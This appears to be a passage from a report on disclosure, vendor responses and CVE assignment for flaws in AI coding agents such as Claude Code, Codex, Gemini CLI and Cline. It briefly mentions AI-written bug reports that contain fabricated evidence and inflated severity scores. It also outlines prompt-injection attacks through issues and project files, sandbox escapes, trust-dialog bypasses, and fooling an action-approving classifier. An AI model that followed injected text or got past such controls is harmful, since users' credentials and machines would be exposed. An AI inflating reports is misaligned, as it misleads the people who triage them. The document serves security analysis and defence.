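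Frequent collisions are weak evidence that few flaws remain. Teams searching independently would rarely find the same flaw if there were many, but these teams probably did not search independently. Trend Micro describes the flaws in each of Codex and Claude Code as similar, and traces problems in all three coding agents partly to common developer tools whose capabilities have become liabilities. Teams that start from the same tools are likely to find the same flaws first, and may all miss the less obvious ones.

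The contest gives finders a firmer timetable than Anthropic's bounty terms. Makers had 90 days to release fixes before technical details became public (Paganini, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three*). Access is more restricted, though. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, Childs (2026) announced that coding agents would return in October, but that entrants would need at least $15,000 in lifetime earnings from ZDI after the flood of registrations for Berlin. The organisers reserved the right to admit up to ten newcomers.

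### When nobody answers: Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers accepted private vulnerability reports through GitHub and published a security email address. On January 1, 2026, the independent researcher Adnan Khan reported a flaw through both channels. The flaw was in Cline's development process, not in the program that users install. An automated workflow gave Claude broad permissions and ran it on every issue filed by the public, so a prompt injection in an issue could let an attacker steal the credentials that Cline used to publish releases.

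In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes sending follow-up emails on January 8 and February 7 and trying to message Cline's chief executive on January 18. The only reply was a ticket number. On February 9, after 39 days, Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow the same day and made its first fix about 30 minutes after publication, according to Bargury (2026) in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

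At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used a Cline publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline confirmed the time in its advisory and in a message to Khan. The version stayed available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, and a researcher judged the overall impact to be low because OpenClaw is not itself malicious (The Hacker News, 2026).

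Earlier events suggest that Khan's publication did not cause the misuse that followed eight days later. Using archived GitHub records, Bargury found that another account had attacked Cline's workflow on January 28, 12 days before Khan published. The attacker had probably seen a test copy of the project that Khan had left public. Khan was less sure how the intruder got in, but also found signs of tampering in Cline's release process between January 31 and February 3. If Bargury's reconstruction is right, Cline had 27 days in which a reply to the private report could have prevented the theft, and delaying publication would only have left the workflow open to attack for longer.

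Cline also missed a later warning. On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan that they held Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. After the unauthorised release, it admitted that on February 9 it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active, and that its response time to the first report "was unacceptable". Publication led Cline to fix the workflow within the hour, but Cline did not check that the stolen credentials had stopped working.

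### One flaw, four makers

Unlike Khan, who had only one maker to reach, AIR's researchers had four when they found Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins. A plugin marketplace can review a plugin and then pin it, which means recording the exact version that agents should install. All four agents requested the pinned version but did not verify that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute unreviewed code, and the agent would still report a normal installation.

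According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw in May 2026 and reported it in June. AIR published on September 17, 79 to 108 days after the report, depending on the day in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) described the makers' responses four days later. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

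When a flaw affects several makers, the finder usually coordinates disclosure unless someone else takes over. Anthropic's older terms asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company. Its bounty terms say only that finders are free to do so. Coordination centres such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help when a case involves many makers, but they cannot force a company to release a fix.

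The finder then has to choose a publication date that suits products at different stages of repair. Once one maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the mistake, then look for it in the other products. With Plugin4Shell, AIR could not realistically wait for every maker, since Google had no fix planned. Publishing warned users of Copilot and Gemini CLI, but it also told attackers about a flaw that those users could not yet patch.

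AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because each agent decides which code to install. In other cases, a shared supplier can help. In November 2025, the security company Koi began reporting a flaw that several AI code editors had inherited through the same configuration file, which recommended extensions. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* (2026) says the Eclipse Foundation, which runs a registry of these extensions, responded quickly.

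The editors' makers handled Koi's reports differently. Google closed Koi's report twice on November 25 as something it would not fix, then accepted it the next day after Koi explained the attack again. Google shipped a partial fix on December 26 and marked the flaw as fixed on January 1. Cursor acknowledged and fixed the problem on December 1. The maker of Windsurf, another AI code editor, never replied.

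Such cases will probably recur, because makers tend to make similar choices. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) covers research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as their makers ran them in their own GitHub projects. The three companies shipped similar default configurations, so customers who copied those configurations could end up with the same weaknesses.

### More reports, and more polished ones

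Makers have to pick out reports like Khan's and Koi's from a growing number of weaker ones. On July 30, 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on vulnerabilities found with AI in all kinds of software, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said the number of reports they received had risen tenfold or more. They described duplicates, false positives and reports written without regard to what a product was meant to withstand. Teams had built up backlogs, and many participants mentioned burnout.

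Several participants noticed that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer. That does not necessarily save time, because a wrong report may now be long, well written and come with a plausible demonstration. Someone has to test it before rejecting it. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described submissions with fabricated evidence, and warned that models can exaggerate severity when asked to score it without working through the criteria. Other participants had seen real improvement, especially in the demonstrations, but most of them still had more work than before.

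The forum's survey is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size, because people with a growing workload had more reason to attend. Of the participants, 49% helped receive and validate reports. The organisers treated the survey as a trial. In a separate talk, Ben Edwards of the data company Empirical Security pointed to signs of recent growth in published CVE records, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes.

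Anthropic tries to limit this work by requiring a demonstration and reserving the right to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. This makes finders do more of the checking and helps Anthropic's staff reach serious reports sooner. Speed matters because overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate findings within the expected disclosure period, as Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the forum.

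Software can do some of the sorting. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the reported flaw's severity in the context of the project, and prepares a summary for a human reviewer. Such a tool can recognise a duplicate report of an unpublished flaw only if the maker lets it search the private reports.

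## When does the maker agree that it is a vulnerability?

A maker can close a report as "Informative" even when it reaches the right team and includes a working demonstration. HackerOne uses this label for reports that describe something real but call for no fix. In most such cases, the finder and the maker agree on what the software does but disagree on what the maker had promised.

That promise depends on what the harness told the user, which mode the user chose, who controlled the input that did the harm, and which boundary the maker said would hold. For example, an agent may change a project file that another program on the computer later runs. Cursor fixed a flaw of roughly this kind, CVE-2026-48124, but Anthropic considers a similar sequence of events the user's responsibility in one mode of Claude Code.

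### Written exclusions

In auto-accept-edits mode, Claude Code can change any file in the current folder without asking about each edit. Anthropic acknowledges in its bounty terms that other software may then run those files, but it calls this "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode" and does not consider it a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, Pwn2Own excludes attacks that depend on switched-off protections.

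This exclusion is narrow. A user who turns the mode on has accepted edits only inside one folder, so an agent that wrote elsewhere on the disk would still be breaking a promise.

Anthropic also excludes a longer list of findings from rewards, including social engineering, compromises by insiders and hijacked dependencies. It can refuse to pay for a finding without denying that it is a vulnerability, and it explicitly denies this only for auto-accept-edits. It also ranks flaws in its own projects' automated GitHub workflows as "non-core" unless the finder shows that they affect something more important.

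Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and its terms provide no way to appeal. But if Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws disclosed before the change.

### A flaw repaired with a sentence

In September 2025, Anthropic published an advisory for a flaw in Claude Code that it fixed by rewriting a warning. The trust dialog asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), it did not properly explain that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Version 1.0.87 clarified the text, and Anthropic credited the person who reported the flaw, as it would for any other.

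GitLab scores this flaw, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, at 8.8, the same as CVE-2025-59536, in which a project's code ran before the user had answered the dialog. The score reflects what an attacker can do once the user says yes. The new wording does not change that, and it protects only people who read the warning and then decline.

The advisory still sets a precedent, because Anthropic accepted that asking for permission unclearly can be a security flaw even when the code works as intended. That makes it harder to settle later disputes by pointing out that the user agreed.

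### Three answers at Black Hat

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat USA conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the makers could not blame the failures on a user's misconfiguration, because Meged had attacked their own projects in the default configurations. Meged traced all the failures to one kind of mistake, in which a product marks something as safe and a later component uses it with more authority than that decision allowed for.

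The makers' responses differed, as Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, sets out.

| Agent | Response | Public identifier | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Several patches | CVE-2026-54316, scored 6.0 | Updating |
| Gemini CLI | A new trust model for CI | CVE-2026-12537, scored 10.0 | Updating, then reviewing each workflow |
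| Codex | Changes to OpenAI's own workflow, and a documented warning | None reported | Redesigning any similar workflow |

Anthropic's single CVE ID, CVE-2026-54316, understates what Meged found because it covers only the last of three flaws. According to Witts, Meged found each later flaw after Anthropic had patched the one before. The last flaw arose because Claude Code had pre-approved an entire website for its web-fetching tool, including pages that an attacker could control, so requests to those pages needed no permission. OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) scores this flaw 6.0 (Medium), counting only a loss of confidentiality. The first flaw, which the CVE does not cover, had let Meged run arbitrary code.

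Anthropic may not have accepted every reported flaw as a vulnerability, either. According to a Korean news report, *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026), Anthropic responded that the flaws in Claude Code disclosed at the conference were "as designed".

Google responded to Meged with the advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g and stopped Gemini CLI from automatically trusting project folders in CI. In April, the flaw had a severity score of 10.0 but no CVE ID (The Hacker News, 2026). It received one in June. The official CVE record, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), cites only that advisory, lists the same fixed versions and also credits Meged, so the two clearly describe the same flaw.

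However, the CVE record describes only the problem with project files, while the advisory also covers the mode that ignored the user's list of permitted commands. Underhill's account of the Black Hat attack mentions a way around restricted shell commands, which sounds closer to the second problem, so the CVE ID may not cover everything Meged demonstrated.

Google's new trust model also makes users decide whether to trust a folder, but it still depends on trust. In the advisory, which Corgea reproduces, Google tells users to mark the folder as trusted if their workflows handle only trusted contributions. If their workflows handle strangers' contributions, Google tells them to follow its guidance on hardening the workflows and then apply the same setting. The instructions don't include any check by Gemini CLI that users hardened their workflows.

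In OpenAI's case, an attacker could plant instructions during one stage of a workflow that would carry over into a later stage with more privileges. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file that held the instructions as an untrusted input. This fix treats Codex's behaviour as intended, because Codex is supposed to read that file, and treats the workflow built around it as the mistake. Witts's statement that all the vulnerabilities have been patched is true of OpenAI's project, but Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be exposed.

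The three companies responded differently partly because the flaws were different. Anthropic had chosen which website to pre-approve, and Gemini CLI ignored a strict list of permitted commands in the situation for which Google had recommended one. Each company could fix its own product for every user. The boundary between stages in OpenAI's workflow existed only in that workflow, so a new version of Codex might not have fixed it. Still, OpenAI wrote both the agent and the workflow, and if its own engineers missed the danger, its customers could easily have missed it too.

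### Three disputed IDs in Claude Code

After Claude Code's source leaked on March 31, 2026, Phoenix Security reported three places where outside text could end up in a command that Claude Code ran. VulnCheck, a security company and CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), published them on April 6 as CVE-2026-35020, CVE-2026-35021 and CVE-2026-35022. On May 29, VulnCheck rejected two of the three.

CVE-2026-35020 depends on an environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits when it starts. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that controlling such a setting "implies existing code execution capability", so "no security boundary is crossed". Phoenix Security disputes this premise in *Claude Code Critical vulnerability*, arguing that "controlling an environment variable does not require code execution on the target", since ordinary configuration files can set one.

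Each position is right about some machines. On a computer where only the owner sets environment variables, an attacker who can change them gains little by doing so. But if a project's files can set them, someone who can only contribute text to the project can use them to run code. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) cites Anthropic's view that such access is "outside the threat model of CLI tools" (tools run from a command line) as the reason for rejection.

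The dispute over CVE-2026-35022 matters more, because it concerns what protection non-interactive mode should provide. Claude Code can get a login credential by running a helper, which is a command specified in its settings. In an interactive session, the user must accept the trust dialog before a project's settings can run that command, but non-interactive mode skips the dialog. Anthropic replied that this mode "intentionally delegates trust decisions to the automation caller", meaning whoever set up the automated job.

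Phoenix Security answered that the automation caller "does not control the workspace content". A job that checks proposed changes downloads whatever a contributor has submitted, which may include altered settings. Phoenix Security also complained that Anthropic had given callers a responsibility but no way to meet it, such as an option to switch helpers off or to accept only settings they had already reviewed.

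Anthropic compared its helpers to a similar feature in Git. Phoenix Security responded that Git's feature had produced at least seven CVEs since 2020, after which Git's developers added checks on its inputs. A more basic difference is that a Claude Code project can carry its own settings, while copying someone's Git project does not copy that person's Git configuration, so a stranger's Git project cannot normally choose the helper.

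VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) sided with Anthropic because the command's help text already warned people to use non-interactive mode only in trusted directories, which made the behaviour "intended and described". Phoenix Security had nearly conceded this, calling the helpers "a feature with insufficient security controls, not a bug". Its complaint is that the design is poor, which can be true even if the documentation describes it accurately.

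The remaining ID, CVE-2026-35021, concerns file names that Claude Code passed to a text editor. The April 13 version of VulnCheck's record, *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026), marks it as disputed and scores it 8.4. In principle this is the strongest of the three reports, because anyone who contributes to a project can name a file, and few users would expect a file's name to run a command. But Phoenix Security had weaker evidence for this report, because it tested the relevant code pattern in a separate setup that imitated Claude Code and did not show the whole attack working in the product.

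Other databases can also keep listing a vulnerability after a dispute ends with its ID being rejected. OSV's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via Authentication Helper* (2026), a copy of the record for CVE-2026-35022 last modified on July 8, still showed a Critical score of 9.3 almost six weeks after VulnCheck withdrew the ID.

### Google's two downgrades

In July 2026, the security company Pillar published a series of sandbox escapes in four coding agents. Two of them affected Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. In one, Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers allowed any operation its rules did not forbid, which left some ways to escape. In the other, the agent wrote a project file that the editor later acted on outside the sandbox, despite a protective setting called Secure Mode.

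Google put both reports in a category named "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and praised their quality, then downgraded them as difficult to exploit. For the first, it said an attack would require "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection". The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* contrasts this with the other three products in the series, whose makers had patched the flaws. OpenAI paid a high-severity bug bounty for one of the findings in Codex.

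*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that makers draw the boundary in the wrong place. Sandboxes typically let an agent write inside the project and protect everything outside it, but programs outside the sandbox treat many project files as instructions. The damage an agent can do therefore "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Pillar sells a product that monitors how files pass from agents to these programs, so it has a reason to describe the problem broadly.

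Google has a fair reason to lower a severity rating, because an attack is harder when the victim must first trust a hostile project. The Gemini CLI flaw that Google scored at 10.0 required nothing from the victim. But a sandbox has to work even after a prompt injection succeeds, so an attack's need for an injection is little evidence of whether the sandbox worked.

The Secure Mode finding and Anthropic's auto-accept-edits exclusion both involve files that an agent changes and other software later runs. Anthropic can reasonably hold its user responsible for the result, because a Claude Code user in auto-accept-edits mode has asked for fewer checks. Someone using Secure Mode has asked for more, so Google would have a much weaker case for doing the same. Its decision to call the finding valid suggests that it knew this.

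### Whom must the tool trust?

The best argument for "working as intended" is that developers want coding agents to run tests, install packages and start a project's tools, all of which involves executing code that somebody else wrote. Software cannot reliably tell from a command's text whether it is safe, so at some point it has to rely on a person's judgment that the project is safe. The person setting up an automated job also knows things the harness cannot determine, such as who may submit changes and whether the job has access to any secrets.

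More trust prompts would not necessarily help. If a harness asked for trust again after every change to a project, it would constantly interrupt users, who would soon approve without reading. Some attacks also need only the access that the agent requires for its job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes research that reached this conclusion about using Claude Code and Codex for security work.

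The counterargument is that users cannot consent to what a dialog does not explain. Anthropic accepted this in 2025 when it rewrote its warning, but the problem seems to have returned. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and the command-line agents of Cursor and Copilot all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's dialog once warned about these servers and let users decline them, but Anthropic removed that warning in version 2.1. Removing a specific warning should count as a security regression if making the wording clearer counts as a fix.

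Users can also misunderstand how long trust lasts. In Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Antunovic describes the rule shared by Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI: "When you approved the folder, you approved every future change". The approval therefore covers changes the developer has never inspected, including any a stranger adds months later. Antunovic reports that all three makers closed the finding without a fix. Anthropic marked it Informative, OpenAI gave it the lowest priority and Google chose "Won't Fix". Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is by design.

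The reply is strongest for interactive use, because the dialog appears when a developer wants to start work and may be the only explanation they ever see. It is weaker in CI, where an engineer deliberately chooses a non-interactive mode and can be expected to read about it first. Even there, a warning about trusted directories doesn't much help an engineer who has to check contributions from strangers. They need a way to run the agent without accepting the contributor's settings.

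Neither argument settles the dispute. A tool that runs code has to trust someone, but that does not show the user knew what they were agreeing to. Whether users understand these dialogs is a factual question, and so far the dispute has relied on close readings of the dialogs. A better test would be to show developers a dialog, let them answer it, and then ask them what the project could now do on their machines.

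### Questions for a neutral judge

Someone with no stake in the outcome could decide most of these cases by asking four questions:

1. What had the maker promised, in its documentation, its dialogs and its default settings, on the day of the report?
2. What could the attacker do before the attack, and what could they do afterwards?
3. Did a person with authority over the machine choose the behaviour, and did the harness describe its effect at the moment of choice?
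4. Could that person have refused the risky part and still used the feature?

The first question includes a date so that a maker cannot answer a report by documenting the behaviour afterwards. The second replaces arguments about whether a kind of access is "equivalent" to running code with a comparison an engineer can test. Under the third, defaults count as the maker's choices, because a user who never changed a setting has not accepted its risks. The fourth addresses Phoenix Security's fairest complaint, that a maker should not assign a responsibility without providing the means to meet it.

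The maker should decide whether a finding is a vulnerability before considering how difficult the attack is, and difficulty should affect only the severity score. Google kept the two decisions separate when it called the Antigravity findings valid and then downgraded them.

| Case | Likely judgement | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files in auto-accept-edits mode | Not a vulnerability | The user chose the mode |
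| Claude Code, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Vulnerability | The dialog did not explain its effect |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | Vulnerability | Anthropic had pre-approved the website by default |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | Vulnerability | Trust was automatic, and nobody had granted it |
| Codex workflow | Flaw in the workflow, less clearly in Codex | The broken boundary belonged to the workflow |
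| Claude Code, CVE-2026-35020 | Depends on the installation | Whether outsiders can set the variable |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-35021 | Vulnerability, if it works in the product | Outsiders can choose file names |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-35022 | Close | A prior warning, but no way to refuse helpers |
| Antigravity, both findings | Vulnerability, severity open to argument | The sandbox did not contain the agent |

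CVE-2026-35022 is the hardest case to decide, as a comparison with the Gemini CLI flaw shows. Both harnesses let a project's settings take effect in automated jobs without anyone's approval, and both could let an outsider run code when a job handled untrusted contributions. Google treated this as a flaw of maximum severity and changed the default, which broke some customers' workflows. Anthropic kept its default, and VulnCheck accepted that choice because of a warning in the help text. Someone who gave most weight to the written promise would agree with VulnCheck, while someone more concerned with whether the engineer could refuse the helpers would probably ask Anthropic to add an option to refuse them, whatever happened to the CVE ID.

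## Which flaws get a CVE ID, and which do not?

VulnCheck could withdraw the CVE ID for Claude Code's credential helpers because it had assigned that ID. Another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) might have kept it, since the rules that all CNAs follow leave much to their judgment. The CVE Program's current version of those rules took effect on August 25, 2026. It uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options, and many of the rules relevant to agent harnesses use SHOULD or MAY.

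### From report to identifier

A CNA first decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, which the rules define as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the maker says it is one, other CNAs should agree, but the rules contain no similar recommendation for when the maker says it isn't.

Many harness disputes concern settings, and the August version expands the guidance on them. A CNA should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. The CNA may decline to do so if the default is consistently well documented and widely known, and should decline if an authorised user made a well-documented change to the default.

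This guidance fits several of the disputed cases. Claude Code's overly broad list of safe commands, CVE-2025-55284, was a default. Auto-accept-edits mode is a documented choice, so Anthropic's exclusion of it is consistent with the rules. Non-interactive mode is also a documented choice, which supports VulnCheck's rejection of CVE-2026-35022. But that mode runs a project's helpers by default, and the rules don't specify how to treat a risky default inside an option the user chose.

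Under another rule, a CNA should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it could matter more as harnesses let models approve actions. For example, wording that gets the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode to approve a harmful command probably wouldn't qualify for a CVE ID. If the harness ran the command because it couldn't parse the classifier's answer, that flaw would still qualify. If so, some permission failures would stop qualifying for CVE IDs when a model approves actions instead of the user.

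The CNA must also work out how many vulnerabilities there are and which products contain them. It should give separate IDs to flaws that engineers could fix independently, and a single ID if it can't tell. The two problems in Google's advisory for Gemini CLI look like they could be fixed independently, so they could have had two IDs instead of one.

When several products have the same flaw, the number of CVE IDs depends on whether they share the faulty code. Products that share the code must share an ID, but if developers made the same mistake separately in each product, each should get its own. Plugin4Shell would therefore probably warrant an ID for each affected agent. For a shared specification such as MCP, a CNA must assign a single ID if there is no secure way to use the specification. Otherwise, each product known to use it insecurely needs its own ID.

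Finally, the CNA checks that the flaw is within its scope. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the maker, has the right of first refusal. It should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is public or soon will be. The rules particularly recommend disclosure and an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI.

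### When the maker declines

If a maker declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. In the table, as in the CVE Program, a Root is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and a CNA of Last Resort assigns IDs that no other CNA will.

| Is the flaw public? | Maker's response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refuses, has said in advance that it will refuse, or stays silent for 72 hours | A Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
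| No | Says there is no vulnerability | The person requesting the ID must follow the dispute process |
| No | Agrees that there is a vulnerability but won't assign | The requester may ask a CNA of Last Resort, or assign the ID if it is itself a CNA with suitable scope |

MITRE, the US non-profit that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, also runs a CNA of Last Resort. It expects disputes over whether a flaw should get an ID when a maker uses a "bug bar", assigning IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Once the maker has declined, MITRE puts the finder's request in the same queue as every other. MITRE covers many flaws briefly instead of a few in depth, so a finder who wins the dispute may get a record without a severity score or weakness type.

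MITRE does not publish records for flaws that are still secret, so the finder has to publish first, which can conflict with a bounty's confidentiality terms. The August rules partly address this by requiring a maker that is a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign it and publish the record. A maker that doesn't offer this gives up its right of first refusal. Given its bounty's confidentiality terms, Anthropic would probably need a separate route for CVE requests or an exemption for them in those terms.

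If a CNA still can't decide whether a flaw qualifies after a good-faith effort, it should assign the CVE ID so that people can refer to the issue by one name while they argue about it.

### What OpenAI will and won't number

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its assignment policy, published on November 20, 2025, is narrower than the CVE Program's rules (OpenAI, 2025).

| Finding | Treatment under OpenAI's policy |
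|---|---|
| Exploitable and important flaw in software that OpenAI distributes | Generally gets an ID, including when users must act to fix it |
| Flaw on OpenAI's servers | Generally gets no ID |
| Defence-in-depth fix, which strengthens a backup safeguard | No ID |
| Misconfiguration | No ID |
| Informational finding | No ID |
| Jailbreak, hallucination or other model safety issue | Outside the policy, with separate reporting channels |

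A flaw in the Codex program on a developer's computer can therefore qualify, while the same coding mistake in a service that OpenAI hosts generally would not. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this distinction, because it can repair its servers for everyone at once and customers have nothing to install. Customers might still want to know whether their data was at risk before the repair. The CVE Program also allows IDs for hosted services and has a special tag for them.

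The word "misconfiguration" is less clear because OpenAI's policy doesn't distinguish between unsafe settings a customer chose and unsafe defaults OpenAI shipped. Refusing an ID fits the rules in the first case, but the rules recommend treating an unsafe default as a vulnerability. The Codex workflow that Meged attacked shows a similar gap. OpenAI did not distribute it as software, so it probably didn't need an ID under the policy, but organisations with similar workflows had no identifier to search for.

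OpenAI also limits the policy to flaws found outside its "standard internal security processes". If an OpenAI engineer finds a serious flaw in Codex and fixes it in the next release, the policy does not call for an ID, even though users need the release just as much as if an outsider had reported the flaw. The CVE Program recommends assigning an ID when others need to act, with no exception based on who found the flaw, but OpenAI is not required to follow that recommendation.

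A finder can still get a CVE ID for a public flaw that OpenAI's policy excludes, though this takes extra work and probably more time. By publishing its exclusions, OpenAI has stated in advance that it will refuse to assign some IDs, and in that situation a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

### Claude Code before and after July 2026

For most of Claude Code's history, Anthropic could not assign CVE IDs to flaws in its own products. It published its advisories on GitHub, which assigned the IDs. According to MITRE's record for CVE-2026-39861, the sandbox escape through symbolic links, GitHub reserved the ID on April 7, 2026 and published the record two weeks later. NVD also lists GitHub as the CNA for the later worktree flaw, CVE-2026-55607.

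Researchers who disagreed with Anthropic could go to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), as Phoenix Security's reports went to VulnCheck. Because Anthropic was not a CNA, it had no right to decide first whether to assign those IDs and had to contest them after VulnCheck published them.

The CVE Program designated Anthropic as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). The article gives the scope as vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. The date and wording come from trade press. The authoritative source is the CVE Program's list of partners, where the program must publish every approved scope.

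The designation followed a push to involve AI companies more closely in the CVE program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported a CISA official's call for this in April 2026, shortly after the number of CNAs passed 500.

A maker that assigns its own IDs gains control over the timing and content of CVE records. Anthropic can now reserve an ID as soon as it confirms a report, without involving GitHub. It writes the official description, lists the affected versions, normally supplies the first severity score and can correct the record. Most importantly, other CNAs must let it decide first whether a flaw gets an ID. Users may benefit too, because the maker knows best which versions contain a flaw.

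The drawback is that Anthropic now has the first say on whether its own products have vulnerabilities. It already had some of this power, since GitHub mainly assigned CVE IDs to flaws that Anthropic chose to announce. The change is larger for researchers whose reports Anthropic rejects, because they can no longer take a dispute like the one over CVE-2026-35022 straight to another CNA. They must wait for Anthropic's answer and then use the refusal or dispute process. In return, Anthropic has taken on duties, such as responding to requests and meeting the CVE Program's deadlines for publishing records.

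A separate trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, covers flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. A participating company may not assign an ID for a product whose maker is itself a CNA. If OpenAI's models found a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI would have to leave the ID to Anthropic. When the maker is not a CNA, the company that found the flaw may assign an ID after 72 hours if nobody else has.

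The pilot also asks participants to assign IDs to every qualifying flaw that becomes public, whatever its severity, but OpenAI's policy for its own products covers only "important security issues". A company that joined the pilot could therefore assign IDs to less severe flaws in other makers' products than in its own.

### Should a model have a CVE ID?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE IDs should almost always be for flaws in the applications and frameworks that load or serve a model. NVIDIA would leave tampered weights (the numbers a model learns in training) mostly to supply-chain checks. It does not count statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being manipulated by hostile text, as a vulnerability.

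NVIDIA proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It argues that a jailbroken model is doing what it learned in training, and that the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

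The exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in a model's training data that can make it misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. Users can identify and replace the specific set of weights that was poisoned, so an ID could help them, although NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks are often the better tool. The CVE Program's rules leave room for this exception, because a CNA may treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

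NVIDIA's position works well for most harness flaws. Its AI Red Team reported CVE-2025-58764, the command-parsing error in Claude Code, which users could fix by updating. If an ID had been assigned to the model's tendency to follow injected text, users would have had no fixed version to install.

The best objection to NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is that SQL injection has a complete fix, while prompt injection may never have one. NVIDIA points out that when an application passes a visitor's text to a database unsafely, the fault lies with the application, not the database. But for prompt injection, the same rule can assign a flaw to a developer who cannot fully fix it, while the company that trained the model, which could at least reduce the problem, has no CVE record.

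Some models also follow injected instructions more often than others. If a training mistake made one release do so 20 times as often as the release before it, users could avoid the problem by choosing another version, so an ID would pass NVIDIA's second test. It would be hard to set a threshold, though, because no CNA has a standard for how often a model may follow injected instructions before its behaviour counts as a vulnerability.

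The rules also forbid a CNA from refusing an ID solely because the technology is AI, so a CNA could not use NVIDIA's argument to refuse IDs for all AI flaws. NVIDIA avoids this problem by basing its argument on the purpose of an ID. A maker could still misuse the argument by classifying a harness flaw as model behaviour because the attack began with a prompt injection.

The CVE Program's AI Working Group has taken a similar view to NVIDIA's. In January 2025, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, the group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get IDs. By October 1, the Board had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, and could comment on it. The playbook covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models,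 not in the models themselves.

At that meeting, the Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. As of August 2026, the playbook had not become part of the official rules. The current rules refer CNAs to six companion documents, on subjects such as disputes and discontinued products, none of which is about AI. Even if the playbook has appeared elsewhere, the rules do not require CNAs to follow it.

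### Why the tallies differ

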